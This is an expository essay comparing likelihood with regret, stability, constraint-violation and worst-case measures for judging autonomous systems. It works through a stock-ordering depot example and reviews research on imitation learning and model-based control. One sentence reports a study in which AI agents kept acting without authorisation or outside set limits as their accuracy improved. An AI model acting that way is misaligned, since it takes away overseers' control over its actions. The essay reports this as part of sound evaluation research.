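# Regret, stability, constraint violations and worst-case performance as measures of autonomous systems, compared with likelihood

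## What is proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

An autonomous system chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Such systems order stock, steer vehicles and help balance power grids. Many of them contain a statistical model that predicts what will happen next. A common score for such a model is its likelihood, the probability it gave to what then happened. A good likelihood does not by itself show that the system acts well, and researchers in several fields want measures that assess this directly.

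In *Assured Autonomy* (posted December 2025, revised May 2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write, "Metrics should be operational—regret, stability, violation rates, worst-case performance—not likelihood alone." They work in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like supply chains, hospitals and power grids. The sentence appears in their research agenda, where they discuss the shared test problems they think the field needs.

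The paper is conceptual. It sets out a design and an agenda but reports no experiment that compares the four measures with likelihood, so it argues for the measures without giving evidence that they work better. The word "alone" also leaves likelihood a role. Elsewhere, the agenda calls "prediction error or episodic reward alone" insufficient (episodic reward is the total reward a system collects in one run), so the criticism extends beyond prediction scores. That passage calls for violation rates, long-run stability and performance under stress, but omits regret, which is the closest of the four measures to a reward total.

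### A depot that orders stock

A depot that orders stock each evening for the next day serves as an example for comparing the measures. Demand is 100 units on 99% of days and 300 units on the other 1%, called surges, which occur independently from day to day. The depot discards unsold units, at a cost of 1 each. Each missing unit costs 300, which could be the case for spare parts if a customer's machine stands idle without one.

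| Standing order | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a surge day | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0 | 200 missing × 300 = 60,000 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 60,000 = 600 |
| 300 units | 200 unsold × 1 = 200 | 0 | 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 0 = 198 |

No other fixed order beats 300. Each unit from 101 to 300 wastes 1 on 99% of days, an average of 0.99 a day, and saves 300 on 1% of days, an average of 3. Units above 300 only add waste. The units between 101 and 300 would not be worth ordering if surges came on fewer than one day in 301, or about 0.33% of days, because at that rate the expected waste from an extra unit equals the expected saving. A year of records might not be enough to tell whether surges are that rare, since the depot should expect three or four a year at the 1% rate and about one at the 0.33% rate.

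### States, actions, policies and costs

The usual formal setting for problems like the depot's is the Markov decision process. *Eluder dimension* (2026), a mathematical paper on learning to act, gives a compact version with a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for taking each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a run that count.

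A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it has observed. In that paper a policy looks only at the current state. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, let it depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which suits a robot that sees only part of its surroundings. Either way, the expected total cost of a policy π is

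J(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H],

where c_t is the cost at step t and E is the average over everything that chance decides. Yu and colleagues count rewards where this formula counts costs, and a reward is simply a cost with its sign changed.

A rollout is one complete run of a policy, real or simulated. Over a horizon of 30 days, the expected total cost is 18,000 for always ordering 100 and 5,940 for always ordering 300. But about 74% of 30-day rollouts (0.99 to the power 30) contain no surge, and in those, ordering 100 costs nothing while ordering 300 costs 6,000. Someone who watched the depot for one month would therefore probably choose to order 100, even though that policy has the higher expected cost.

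Regret is a policy's cost minus the cost that a stated comparator (another policy or plan) would have incurred. A system is stable if disturbances die out or stay bounded. The violation rate is the share of steps, runs or units of exposure in which the system broke a stated constraint. Worst-case performance is the highest cost over a stated set of conditions.

In the depot, always ordering 100 has an average regret of 402 a day compared with always ordering 300. If the constraint is that no customer goes short, ordering 100 violates it on 1% of days. Its worst day costs 60,000, compared with 200 for always ordering 300. Stability does not apply yet, because yesterday's order does not affect today's problem.

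These definitions repeat the word "stated" because someone has to choose the comparator, the constraint and the set of conditions before the measures can be calculated, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. Calculating a likelihood requires only a model and a record of what happened.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores predictions or proposed actions against recorded data, without carrying out the actions. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system act, so its actions affect the situations it encounters later.

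Self-driving research has the most developed account of why the two disagree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn to turn sensor data into a driving plan. A typical open-loop test measures the distance between the path the system planned and the path a human driver took. The test therefore covers only situations that a human driver got into, while on the road the system faces situations produced by its own earlier actions. If it drifts slightly towards the kerb, it sees a view that is rare in the training data, its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. The open-loop score also penalises a safe path that differs from the recorded one, and the other cars in a recording do not react to the system.

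Closed-loop results also have weaknesses, because they depend on the simulator, on the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking, and on chance. Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. The NAVSIM benchmark, for example, scores planned paths on real sensor recordings for safety, progress and comfort, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the vehicle. Guan and colleagues accept its scores only as proxy evidence.

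Open-loop evaluation can be exact in the depot example because demand there does not depend on orders. Given a full record of demand, an evaluator can calculate what any order would have cost on each past day without placing it. This stops working if the depot records sales instead of demand. Under a standing order of 100, it sells 100 units on both ordinary and surge days, so the policy keeps the surges out of the data an evaluator would use to judge it. If leftover stock carried over, or if disappointed customers went elsewhere for good, even a perfect record of past demand would not be enough, because a different order would have changed the next day's stock or demand.

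Data can still be missing when the system is allowed to act. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) points out that a system under closed-loop test helps generate its own test data, so a policy that never reaches some state leaves the component for that state untested. The paper's case study simulated 24 policy components under three demand regimes, and 17 of the 72 combinations failed the check for usable reference data.

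Two recent papers use "closed-loop" in other senses. Yu and colleagues write about world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. They call a test closed-loop when the policy acts on the world model's predictions instead of in a real environment. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) applies the term to evaluation that uses its results to check the metrics and improve the agent. "Closed-loop evaluation" in an abstract can therefore refer to three quite different procedures.

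### Judging a model, a policy or a whole system

A model makes predictions, such as the probability of a surge at the depot tomorrow. A policy turns that prediction into an order. The deployed system is the policy and everything around it: limits on order size, the supplier, alarms, and the staff who can overrule an order.

Likelihood is a score for the model. Ordering costs and shortages arise only once a policy acts, and the same forecast can support good and bad policies. Suppose the depot has a perfect forecast (a 1% chance of a surge every day) and a manager who orders for the most likely level of demand. The manager orders 100 each evening and pays 600 a day on average. The forecast is already perfect, so a better model could not lower that cost. Likelihood therefore differs from the four measures partly because they judge the policy.

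The distinction is less clear when a generative model is itself the policy, as when a language model reads the depot's records and writes the order. Likelihood is then the probability the model gives to the orders past managers placed. If they always ordered 100, a model that gives 100 a probability near 1 has an almost perfect likelihood but the higher cost. Dai and colleagues raise a similar concern when they object to systems that learn by imitating observed patterns.

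Evaluating the whole system instead of the policy alone can change the result again. Dai and colleagues recommend caps on orders in supply chains to stop panic buying. If the depot uses the best policy but has a cap of 150, the cap reduces the policy's order from 300 to 150, and the average cost is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 45,000 = 499.5 a day. An evaluator who tested the policy without the cap would have reported 198.

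Dai and colleagues cite an experiment by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, in which generative AI models ran the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. In the game, small changes in orders tend to grow into large swings further up the chain. The models managed the chain and kept costs down, but success depended on the choice of model, the guardrails, the data that the agents received and the wording of the prompts. A score from such a test reflects the whole configuration. Dai and colleagues therefore treat assurance as a property of the running system. They require the system to keep its actions feasible, withstand changed conditions, detect and recover from failures, and leave records that people can audit.

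### The argument, premise by premise

Dai and colleagues do not number their argument, but it comes apart into four premises:

1. Operations have hard constraints. An order that exceeds capacity, or a plan that breaks a conservation law, is an infeasible action and not just a lower-quality one. The authors point to a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars, disclosed by a US regulator in December 2025, over software that could let the cars pass stopped school buses. Regulators treat that as a broken rule, however well the cars drive on average.
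2. Actions feed back. Today's action changes which actions are feasible tomorrow, how much risk the system carries and what it gets to observe, often after a delay.
3. Rare events dominate the cost. Power grid planners already work on this basis: some studies assume one failure, allow the operator to respond, and then assume a second.
4. Likelihood training enforces none of this. A model that learns to produce probable continuations of past data has nothing in its training objective that keeps its actions feasible, its behaviour stable or its rare failures small.

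From these they conclude that evaluation should use measures that register constraints, feedback and rare events.

The first three premises describe the environments where systems work, and how well they hold varies by environment. The depot satisfies the rare-event premise by construction, since the order of 100 incurs its entire average cost on 1% of days. It has no feedback so long as it discards leftover stock, and it has a hard constraint only if somebody declares one. It also shows a limit to the rare-event premise, because average cost ranks the two policies correctly there, even though Dai and colleagues call expected performance "a weak guide" in high-stakes settings. Averages fail when the evaluator has too few rollouts to catch a surge, which is an estimation problem, or when the surge rate changes after the test, which is distribution shift (a difference between test conditions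 and later ones). A worst-case measure is one possible answer to both problems.

The fourth premise leaves a larger gap because it is about training, while the conclusion is about evaluation. A finished model may have a property that training failed to enforce, and a score may reveal a fault that training did nothing to prevent. Yu and colleagues note that some newer training methods do guarantee certain kinds of constraint. Their conclusion therefore needs the further premise that models with good likelihood still act badly often enough to matter. They trace this idea to earlier work on robots and game-playing agents that plan with learned models, where researchers called it objective mismatch. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) reports a related finding from a study by Rabanser and colleagues of fourteen models over eighteen months. Accuracy improved substantially, but cases of agents acting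 without authorisation or outside set limits persisted. This gives the further premise some support, although accuracy is a different measure from likelihood.

Other authors in 2026 also want evaluation to be closer to actual use, though not all start from these premises. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) comes closest, calling for the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of violations and robustness to rare events to be reported alongside task success. Yu and colleagues argue that the test should depend on what a world model is for. They consider video quality a fair target for a model that generates video, but think the test should involve decisions if the model is used to make them.

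In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) review 28 deployments in fields such as education, medicine and software. They are concerned with whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether short-term gains last, and whether averages hide harm to particular groups. They consider benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of utility, which they define as how much using the system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. This standard overlaps little with the four measures. A coding assistant could break no constraint and show low regret on every task, and still leave junior engineers less able to work without it.

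## What likelihood measures and when it is enough

Suppose a demand model gives an outcome x the probability q(x), and the records contain the outcomes x₁ to xₙ. The model's average log loss is

L(q) = −(1/n) × [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂) + … + log q(xₙ)].

The sum in brackets is the log-likelihood of the whole record, so a higher likelihood means a lower log loss. If predictions depend on what came before, as in a language model, each q is the probability given the earlier outcomes. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If a model gave an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the loss is 0.69 nats. At 1% the loss is 4.61 nats, and at zero it is infinite.

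Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average log loss is the same as if it had assigned equal probability to 20 possible words each time. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as log loss.

Some log loss is unavoidable because outcomes are partly random. If P is the true distribution, the expected log loss splits into two parts, as Franca and Tong (2026) set out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*:

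E[−log q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖q), where KL(P‖q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/q(x)).

H(P) is the entropy, the log loss that a perfect forecast would still have. The KL divergence is the extra loss from using q instead of P, which is zero if q equals P and positive otherwise. At the depot, a perfect forecast has an expected log loss of 0.0560 nats a day. An evaluator can calculate L(q) from records but cannot split it into its two parts without knowing P. The evaluator can still compare two models on the same data, because the entropy is the same for both.

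### Why likelihood is the usual score

Likelihood is easy to measure because it requires only held-out data (records kept back from training) and the probabilities the model gave them. Nobody has to build a simulator or let the system act. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, call this kind of evaluation the "simplest, cheapest, and most scalable way to compare models".

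Likelihood also needs no cost function. A manager who cannot say what a missing part costs a customer can still compare forecasts, and depots with different costs can use the same score. Likelihood also uses every recorded day, whereas a record of shortages covers only the days when one occurred. On a day without a surge, a model that put the chance of a surge at 5% has a log loss of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for a model that put it at 0.1%.

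Finally, log loss gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the surge chance is 1% minimizes their expected loss by reporting 1%, since any other report adds a positive KL divergence. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Counting correct forecasts gives no such incentive, because "no surge" is right on 99% of days whether the forecaster thinks the chance is 1% or zero. Many scores are proper, but log loss is the only one that depends solely on the probability given to the event that happened, according to *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018).

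### What held-out data can settle

A ranking of models on held-out data is useful only if it would stay the same with more data. Most 30-day records at the depot contain no surge. On such a record, a model that assigns surges zero probability has a log loss of zero and scores better than a forecast that uses the true probabilities, even though the model's KL divergence from the truth is infinite.

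Aiyer and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a metric "strongly evaluable" if some procedure, given enough independent samples from the true distribution, can reliably pick the better of any two models, up to a small error. A metric is "weakly evaluable" if some procedure can do so up to a constant factor. KL divergence is not even weakly evaluable. Their proof uses two models that agree on almost everything but swap the probabilities of two rare outcomes, so that each model makes a different one far less likely than the other. If both outcomes are rare enough, a sample of any given size will almost certainly contain neither. An evaluator then cannot tell from the data which model is the true one, even though the wrong one can have an arbitrarily large KL divergence.

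Metrics based on bounded tests do better. Such a test assigns each outcome a number within fixed limits, such as 1 if code runs and 0 if it does not, and the metric is the gap between the real average and the model's. Aiyer and colleagues show that samples can estimate this kind of metric to any precision. If the metric is instead the largest gap across a family of yes/no tests, samples can still estimate it to any precision when the family is simple enough in a technical sense. Otherwise, a procedure can still rank models to within a factor of three, but no better.

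They also ask when log loss correctly ranks two models by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In general the ranking can be badly wrong, because one outcome with a tiny predicted probability can dominate the score. The ranking is right if at least one of the two models is already close to the truth, meaning that all its probabilities are within a small percentage of the true ones. This can reassure people comparing good models, but only if they know that at least one of them is that close.

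These are worst-case results over all possible models, and a modest restriction on the models removes much of the difficulty. If the depot only considers models that give both a surge and an ordinary day at least a 0.1% chance, no day's log loss can exceed 6.91, and a long enough record will show how the models rank. Even a bounded metric can take a long time to estimate. The depot's daily cost lies between 0 and 60,000, but estimating the average cost of ordering 100 to within 100 (at two standard errors) would take about 14,000 days, or 39 years.

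Comparisons need less data. About 890 days of demand records are enough to show, at the same standard, that ordering 300 is cheaper than ordering 100. With log loss, it takes about 1,070 days to distinguish a perfect forecast from one that puts the chance of a surge at 0.1%. Both comparisons depend on how many surges the record contains, so likelihood saves no data here even though it scores the forecast every day.

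### Generative perplexity is a different score

Some recent papers report "generative perplexity", which measures how probable a model's own output is under a second, fixed language model, instead of how probable existing text is under the model itself. Researchers use it for diffusion language models, which refine many words of a passage at once instead of writing them in order, because the exact likelihood of these models is usually too hard to compute.

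If G is the distribution of generated text and R is the scoring model, the expected log loss is H(G) + KL(G‖R). The entropy term now depends on the generator, which can lower its loss by producing less varied text. The loss is lowest when the generator always writes the passage to which R assigns the highest probability.

Franca and Tong show that the weakness is easy to exploit. One of their generators is untrained and cycles through the 400 most common tokens (words or word fragments) in a collection of web text. It scores 19.6, while a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters scores 20.7 (lower is better). On another collection, a 64-token version scores 29.4 and real text scores 56.9. Researchers often report the variety of words within each sample as a safeguard, but the 400-token generator passes that check too because its output is more varied than real text.

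The depot could make the same mistake when judging a demand simulator. If the simulator's output is scored under the true probabilities, a simulator that never produces a surge has a log loss of 0.0101 a day, which is better than a perfect simulator's 0.0560. The arguments for likelihood above apply only when the model's probabilities are scored on real data.

### A better likelihood and a worse order

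Suppose the depot has two demand models. The chance of a surge is 0.1% in model A and 5% in model B, while the true chance is 1%. For each model, the depot places the order that would be cheapest if that model were right. Ordering the extra 200 units breaks even when the chance of a surge is about 0.33%.

| Model | Surge chance given | Expected log loss | KL divergence | Order | Regret per day against the best order |
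|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 1% | 0.0560 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| A | 0.1% | 0.0701 | 0.0141 | 100 | 402 |
| B | 5% | 0.0807 | 0.0247 | 300 | 0 |

Model A has the better likelihood but leads to the worse order. The table gives long-run averages, so chance variation in a short record does not explain this. A also has the higher likelihood in any single year with four surges or fewer, which is about 70% of years.

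The rankings reverse because log loss weights events by how often they occur, not by what they cost. A's log loss is 0.050 lower than B's on an ordinary day and 3.91 higher on a surge day, a difference 78 times as large. There are 99 ordinary days for each surge, so A has the lower average log loss. A's order costs 200 less than B's on an ordinary day and 60,000 more on a surge day, a difference 300 times as large, so B has the lower average cost. The two rankings disagree whenever there are between 78 and 300 ordinary days per surge.

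Someone who knows the costs can still score each forecast, by the cost of the action it leads them to take. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a proper score. By this score, A averages 600 a day, while B and the perfect forecast both average 198. Choosing between likelihood and cost is therefore partly choosing between two ways of scoring predictions, one of which needs a cost function.

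### One score for many users

The depot is only one possible user of a demand forecast. If a missing unit costs s and an unsold one costs 1, extra stock is worth holding when the chance of a surge is above t = 1/(s + 1). A depot that relies on a model's estimate q of that chance chooses wrongly if t lies between q and the true chance p, and its regret is proportional to the distance between p and t. For the depot in the example, the regret is 60,200 × (0.01 − 0.00332) = 402.

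KL divergence adds up these distances over every possible threshold:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ (p − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from q to p.

Painsky and Wornell call the factor 1/(t(1 − t)) the weight function of log loss. It gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Model A's divergence of 0.0141 comes from the errors of users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and model B's divergence of 0.0247 comes from those of users with thresholds between 1% and 5%. The depot in the example happens to fall in A's range. If missing units cost 50 each, the threshold would be 1.96% and the right order would be 100. Model B would then lose 98 a day and model A would lose nothing, which agrees with the likelihood ranking.

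The best argument for likelihood as a general-purpose score seems to be that it is a reasonable average over decisions when nobody knows which ones a forecast will be used for. But it is a weak guide to a particular decision whose losses are known.

Painsky and Wornell prove that, for yes/no outcomes, the KL divergence multiplied by a constant is an upper limit on the regret under every proper score that is smooth and convex. For squared error, which is one such score, (p − q)² is never more than the KL divergence. A forecaster who drives the KL divergence towards zero therefore does well on all of these scores. The theorem does not cover the depot, because its cost jumps as the forecast crosses 0.33%.

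Kleinberg and colleagues do cover such jumps, and their findings are less favourable to relying on a single score. They compare a forecaster with someone who always announces the overall frequency of the event. In one example, the event happens half the time, and the forecaster, who predicts with complete certainty, is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Yet a user who bets at nine-to-one odds earns 0.3 a round by following the forecaster and 0.4 by following the overall frequency. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score allows such failures.

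Log loss is unbounded, so that theorem does not apply to it. Selecting by log loss would have ruled out this particular forecaster, because its certain but wrong predictions incur an infinite loss, but the depot example shows that log loss can also produce reversals.

Calibration does protect every user with bounded payoffs. It requires, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no user's regret, relative to following the overall frequency, exceeds four times the forecaster's calibration error (for payoffs between −1 and 1). But this guarantee, too, is useful only when the error is small. Model A is off by 0.9 percentage points and model B by 4, so calibration error ranks them in the same order as likelihood does, and the guarantee for A is a regret of at most 1,080 a day.

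### From log loss to a limit on regret

KL divergence also limits the regret of a single decision directly. Let C_p(a) be the average cost of order a under the true distribution, and C_q(a) its average cost according to the model. Let a_q be the order that is best according to the model and a* the one that is truly best. The regret is then

C_p(a_q) − C_p(a*) = [C_p(a_q) − C_q(a_q)] + [C_q(a_q) − C_q(a*)] + [C_q(a*) − C_p(a*)].

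The middle bracket is never positive, because a_q is the cheapest order according to the model. Each of the other two compares the average cost of one order under two distributions. If costs range from 0 to B, that difference is at most B times the total variation distance, TV. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that TV is at most √(KL/2). Together these give

regret ≤ 2B × TV ≤ 2B × √(KL/2).

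With B = 60,000 and model A's divergence of 0.0141, the limit is about 10,060 a day, while the actual regret is 402. For model B, the limit is about 13,350 and the actual regret is zero, so the formula also ranks the two models in the wrong order.

Most of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality. The true total variation distance for model A is 0.009 (1% minus 0.1%), but the inequality only bounds it at 0.084. Using the true distance would lower the limit to 1,080. The rest of the slack comes from ignoring the details of the decision. The three brackets are 540, −139.8 and 1.8, which add up to 402.

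A calculation specific to the depot gives a much more useful guarantee. Any model with a KL divergence below 0.0044 must put the surge chance above 0.33%, which leads to the right order. Model A's divergence is about three times that threshold. A good enough likelihood is therefore sufficient at the depot, but setting the threshold requires the cost function, which likelihood was supposed to make unnecessary. Checking whether a model meets the threshold also requires an estimate of the entropy, because records show only the total log loss.

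### When the system's own actions shape the data

So far, the depot's orders have not affected the data. But if the depot records sales instead of demand, a standing order of 100 keeps every surge out of the record. A model that gives sales of 100 a probability of 1 then has a log loss of zero, the best possible likelihood. The depot still loses 402 a day, but the likelihood doesn't reflect this loss because it is calculated only from the situations in the record.

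Imitation raises the opposite worry, that a system will reach situations missing from the record. In behaviour cloning, the usual method, developers train a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert at each step, and every step from the first departure onwards counts as a mistake because the policy never recovers. The expected number of mistakes is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the expected mistakes, although the error rate on the expert's data stays the same.

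Researchers long took this as a basic limit of behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with log loss can avoid it. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising log loss on the expert's actions amounts to finding the policy that makes the expert's whole runs most likely.

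For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their argument has three steps:

1. If total reward over a run lies between 0 and R, regret against the expert is at most R times the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once.
2. That chance is the same whether one follows the expert's run or the policy's own run. Until the first departure the two runs coincide, so the first departure always happens in a situation that the expert also reaches.
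3. The chance is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs. This distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and training with log loss makes it small.

When a policy is chosen from N candidates, including the expert's, using n recorded runs, its regret is at most 8R × log(2N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 policies, 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, that is about 8.5% of R. The horizon does not appear in the formula. This is consistent with the calculation above, which held the error rate per step fixed. Here that rate can fall as the horizon grows, because longer runs contain more recorded actions and log loss makes enough use of them.

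Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Regret did not grow noticeably with the horizon in either, but it grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert.

If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the horizon, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to it. If the policy also uses a separate rule for each step, log N grows with the horizon too, and the limit again grows with the square of the horizon. If the expert acts partly at random, regret shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, and in the worst case the number of runs needed grows with the square of the horizon. Regret also depends on the comparator, so a perfect copy of the manager who always orders 100 has no regret against that manager.

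The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the candidate policies include the expert's. A manager may have acted on a phone call that the records do not mention, or the model may be too small to represent what the expert does. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct problems in which some candidate is close to the expert, yet training with log loss selects one whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator avoids this growth but is computationally impractical. They also prove, under a common cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely for a standard class of models.

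### Continuous actions

Unlike the depot's actions, a robot's actions, such as the force on a joint, vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can then fail much more severely, even in systems that seem to tolerate errors well. The systems they study are stable in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step, whether the system runs on its own or the expert controls it. The learner sees the expert's runs but does not know how the system responds to other actions.

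They prove that in some such systems, any "simple" learned policy can have an error in use that grows like 1.05 to the power of the horizon, up to a ceiling, relative to its error on the expert's data. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. A policy is simple here if it responds smoothly to the current state alone, with the same amount of randomness in every state. The result holds however the learner arrives at the policy, so a better training loss cannot avoid this growth.

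The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the expert's data. For one parameter choice, each step multiplies a deviation in a direction the expert never explores by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other, where a is the policy's response to the deviation. Each system's expert chooses a to make the multiplier zero. A learner that cannot tell the systems apart must use the same a for both, but the two multipliers always differ by 2.15, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise gives 1.075 and −1.075, and a small error then grows about 1,400-fold in 100 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable on their own, but a policy that does nothing fails to copy the expert in the situations the data cover.

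In their simulation of such a system, the policy performed worse in use as training went on, even as its error on held-out data fell. Eventually, random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The training loss was squared error, which is equivalent to log loss for a model that predicts a bell curve of fixed width.

The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues' result requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly, with high probability, over a whole run. A depot that orders in whole units can copy an order of 300 exactly, leaving no deviation for the system to amplify, however unstable it is. A depot that orders fuel by volume might come within a millilitre every time and never match. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can estimate a smooth function with an average error of about 1/n from n examples and still have no chance of matching its exact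 value. The total variation distance from the expert is then 1, so the regret bound is the entire range R, which is valid but uninformative.

Their theorem also proves only that bad systems exist, and not every continuous system is bad. For example, the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, but its regret did not grow with the horizon.

Several changes can prevent this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the expert's control is stabilising, the policies are smooth, and the expert's runs are varied enough to cover the surroundings of the usual path. In their simulations, action chunking, which means committing to several actions before looking at the state again, also helped. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows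 up both ideas. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control, there are some problems on which every method that learns only from the expert's runs fails.

Another option is to round each action to one of a fixed set of values, as many robot models already do so that they can predict actions as a language model predicts words. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that, with log loss on rounded actions, the contribution of rounding to regret grows only polynomially with the horizon if two conditions hold. The system under the expert's control must be stable, and a small change in the state must cause only a small change in the probabilities of the rounded actions.

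The rounding method affects whether the second condition holds. Cao and Xie find that dividing the range into even bins tends to preserve it, whereas a learned set of values can have a small average error on the expert's data and still violate it, causing large regret. More demonstrations reduce the error in estimating the expert's policy but do not remove the error from rounding.

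## Experiments that compare prediction scores with performance

In the depot example, the model with the better likelihood led to the worse order, but a constructed example cannot show how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers train many models, score their predictions, run a policy that uses each model, and compare the scores with the policy's performance. Many of these experiments use a prediction score other than likelihood, so they provide only indirect evidence about likelihood.

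### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of how its surroundings respond to actions, and a controller uses the model to choose actions that maximise reward. Developers usually train the model itself to maximise the likelihood of the next state. The gap between these two aims is usually called objective mismatch, after *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020).

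Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 for half-cheetah (making a simulated two-legged figure run). The controller tried out action sequences in the model, carried out the start of the best one and planned again. The researchers averaged each model's reward over ten trials and measured its likelihood on three kinds of data: runs that earned very high reward, data the learning system had collected itself, and data spread over the whole range of states and actions.

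On the high-reward runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. The link weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend on the full-range data. Some weakening is expected, because a controller that keeps the pole upright never reaches most of the possible states, so a model's errors there lower its likelihood without reducing the reward. A likelihood score therefore also depends on the choice of test data, much as regret depends on the choice of comparator.

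During training on the full-range cartpole data, reward peaked and later fell while the held-out log loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data, so the version with the best likelihood was not the best controller.

In their most quoted experiment, Lambert and colleagues started with a cartpole model that produced a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would lower the reward, heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood. They altered only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model very close to a good one can perform badly without having a lower likelihood. It does not show that ordinary training often produces such models, because the search was designed to find one.

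Lambert and colleagues also tried a remedy that gives more weight in training to data near an expert's path. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on data very close to that path did worse, because the controller strays from it in use.

By 2023 there were enough proposed remedies for a survey. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and sorted them into four groups:

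- Distribution correction adjusts for the difference between the training data and the situations the policy reaches.
- Control as inference derives the goals of the model and the policy from a single probability problem.
- Value equivalence, the most common approach, trains the model to get expected future reward right instead of every detail of the next state.
- Differentiable planning trains the model and the planner together, so that both serve the same objective.

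Wei and colleagues describe two ways the mismatch does harm. Small one-step errors compound when the planner simulates many steps ahead, and optimizing a policy for reward tends to lead it to places where the model wrongly predicts high reward. They also note that, in Bayesian theory, learning from one-step transitions loses nothing if the policy fully accounts for uncertainty about the model, though doing so is usually computationally intractable.

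### Better predictions without better plans

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested a newer kind of world model, which predicts a compressed representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. They took a published model for a block-pushing task and trained it for five more passes through the data, repeating this three times with different random seeds. After each pass, they measured the model's squared error in predicting the next physical state and how often a planner using the model reached its goal.

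The first pass cut the error by 32% and raised the success rate from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four cut the error by a further 11% but raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the fifteen versions saved from the end of the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success rate was −0.01.

The planner still had room to improve. For starting positions that were rare in the training data, its success rate rose from 80.0% to 89.2% after the first pass and then slipped to 87.5%. However, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points, and the fifteen versions covered a fairly narrow range of errors.

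The depot would show the same pattern. Suppose the depot improves model A by raising the estimated chance of a surge from 0.1% to 0.5%. The expected log loss falls from 0.0701 to 0.0579, the order changes from 100 to 300, and the average cost falls from 600 a day to 198. Raising the estimate again, to the correct 1%, lowers the log loss to 0.0560 but leaves the average cost at 198, because 300 is already the right order.

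Cheung and He also found that the relationship between prediction error and success differed between tasks. In a doorway-steering task, extra training cut prediction error by 93% with no detectable change in success. In block-pushing, a 40% cut in error came with a 4.9-point gain in success (95% interval 1.1 to 8.9).

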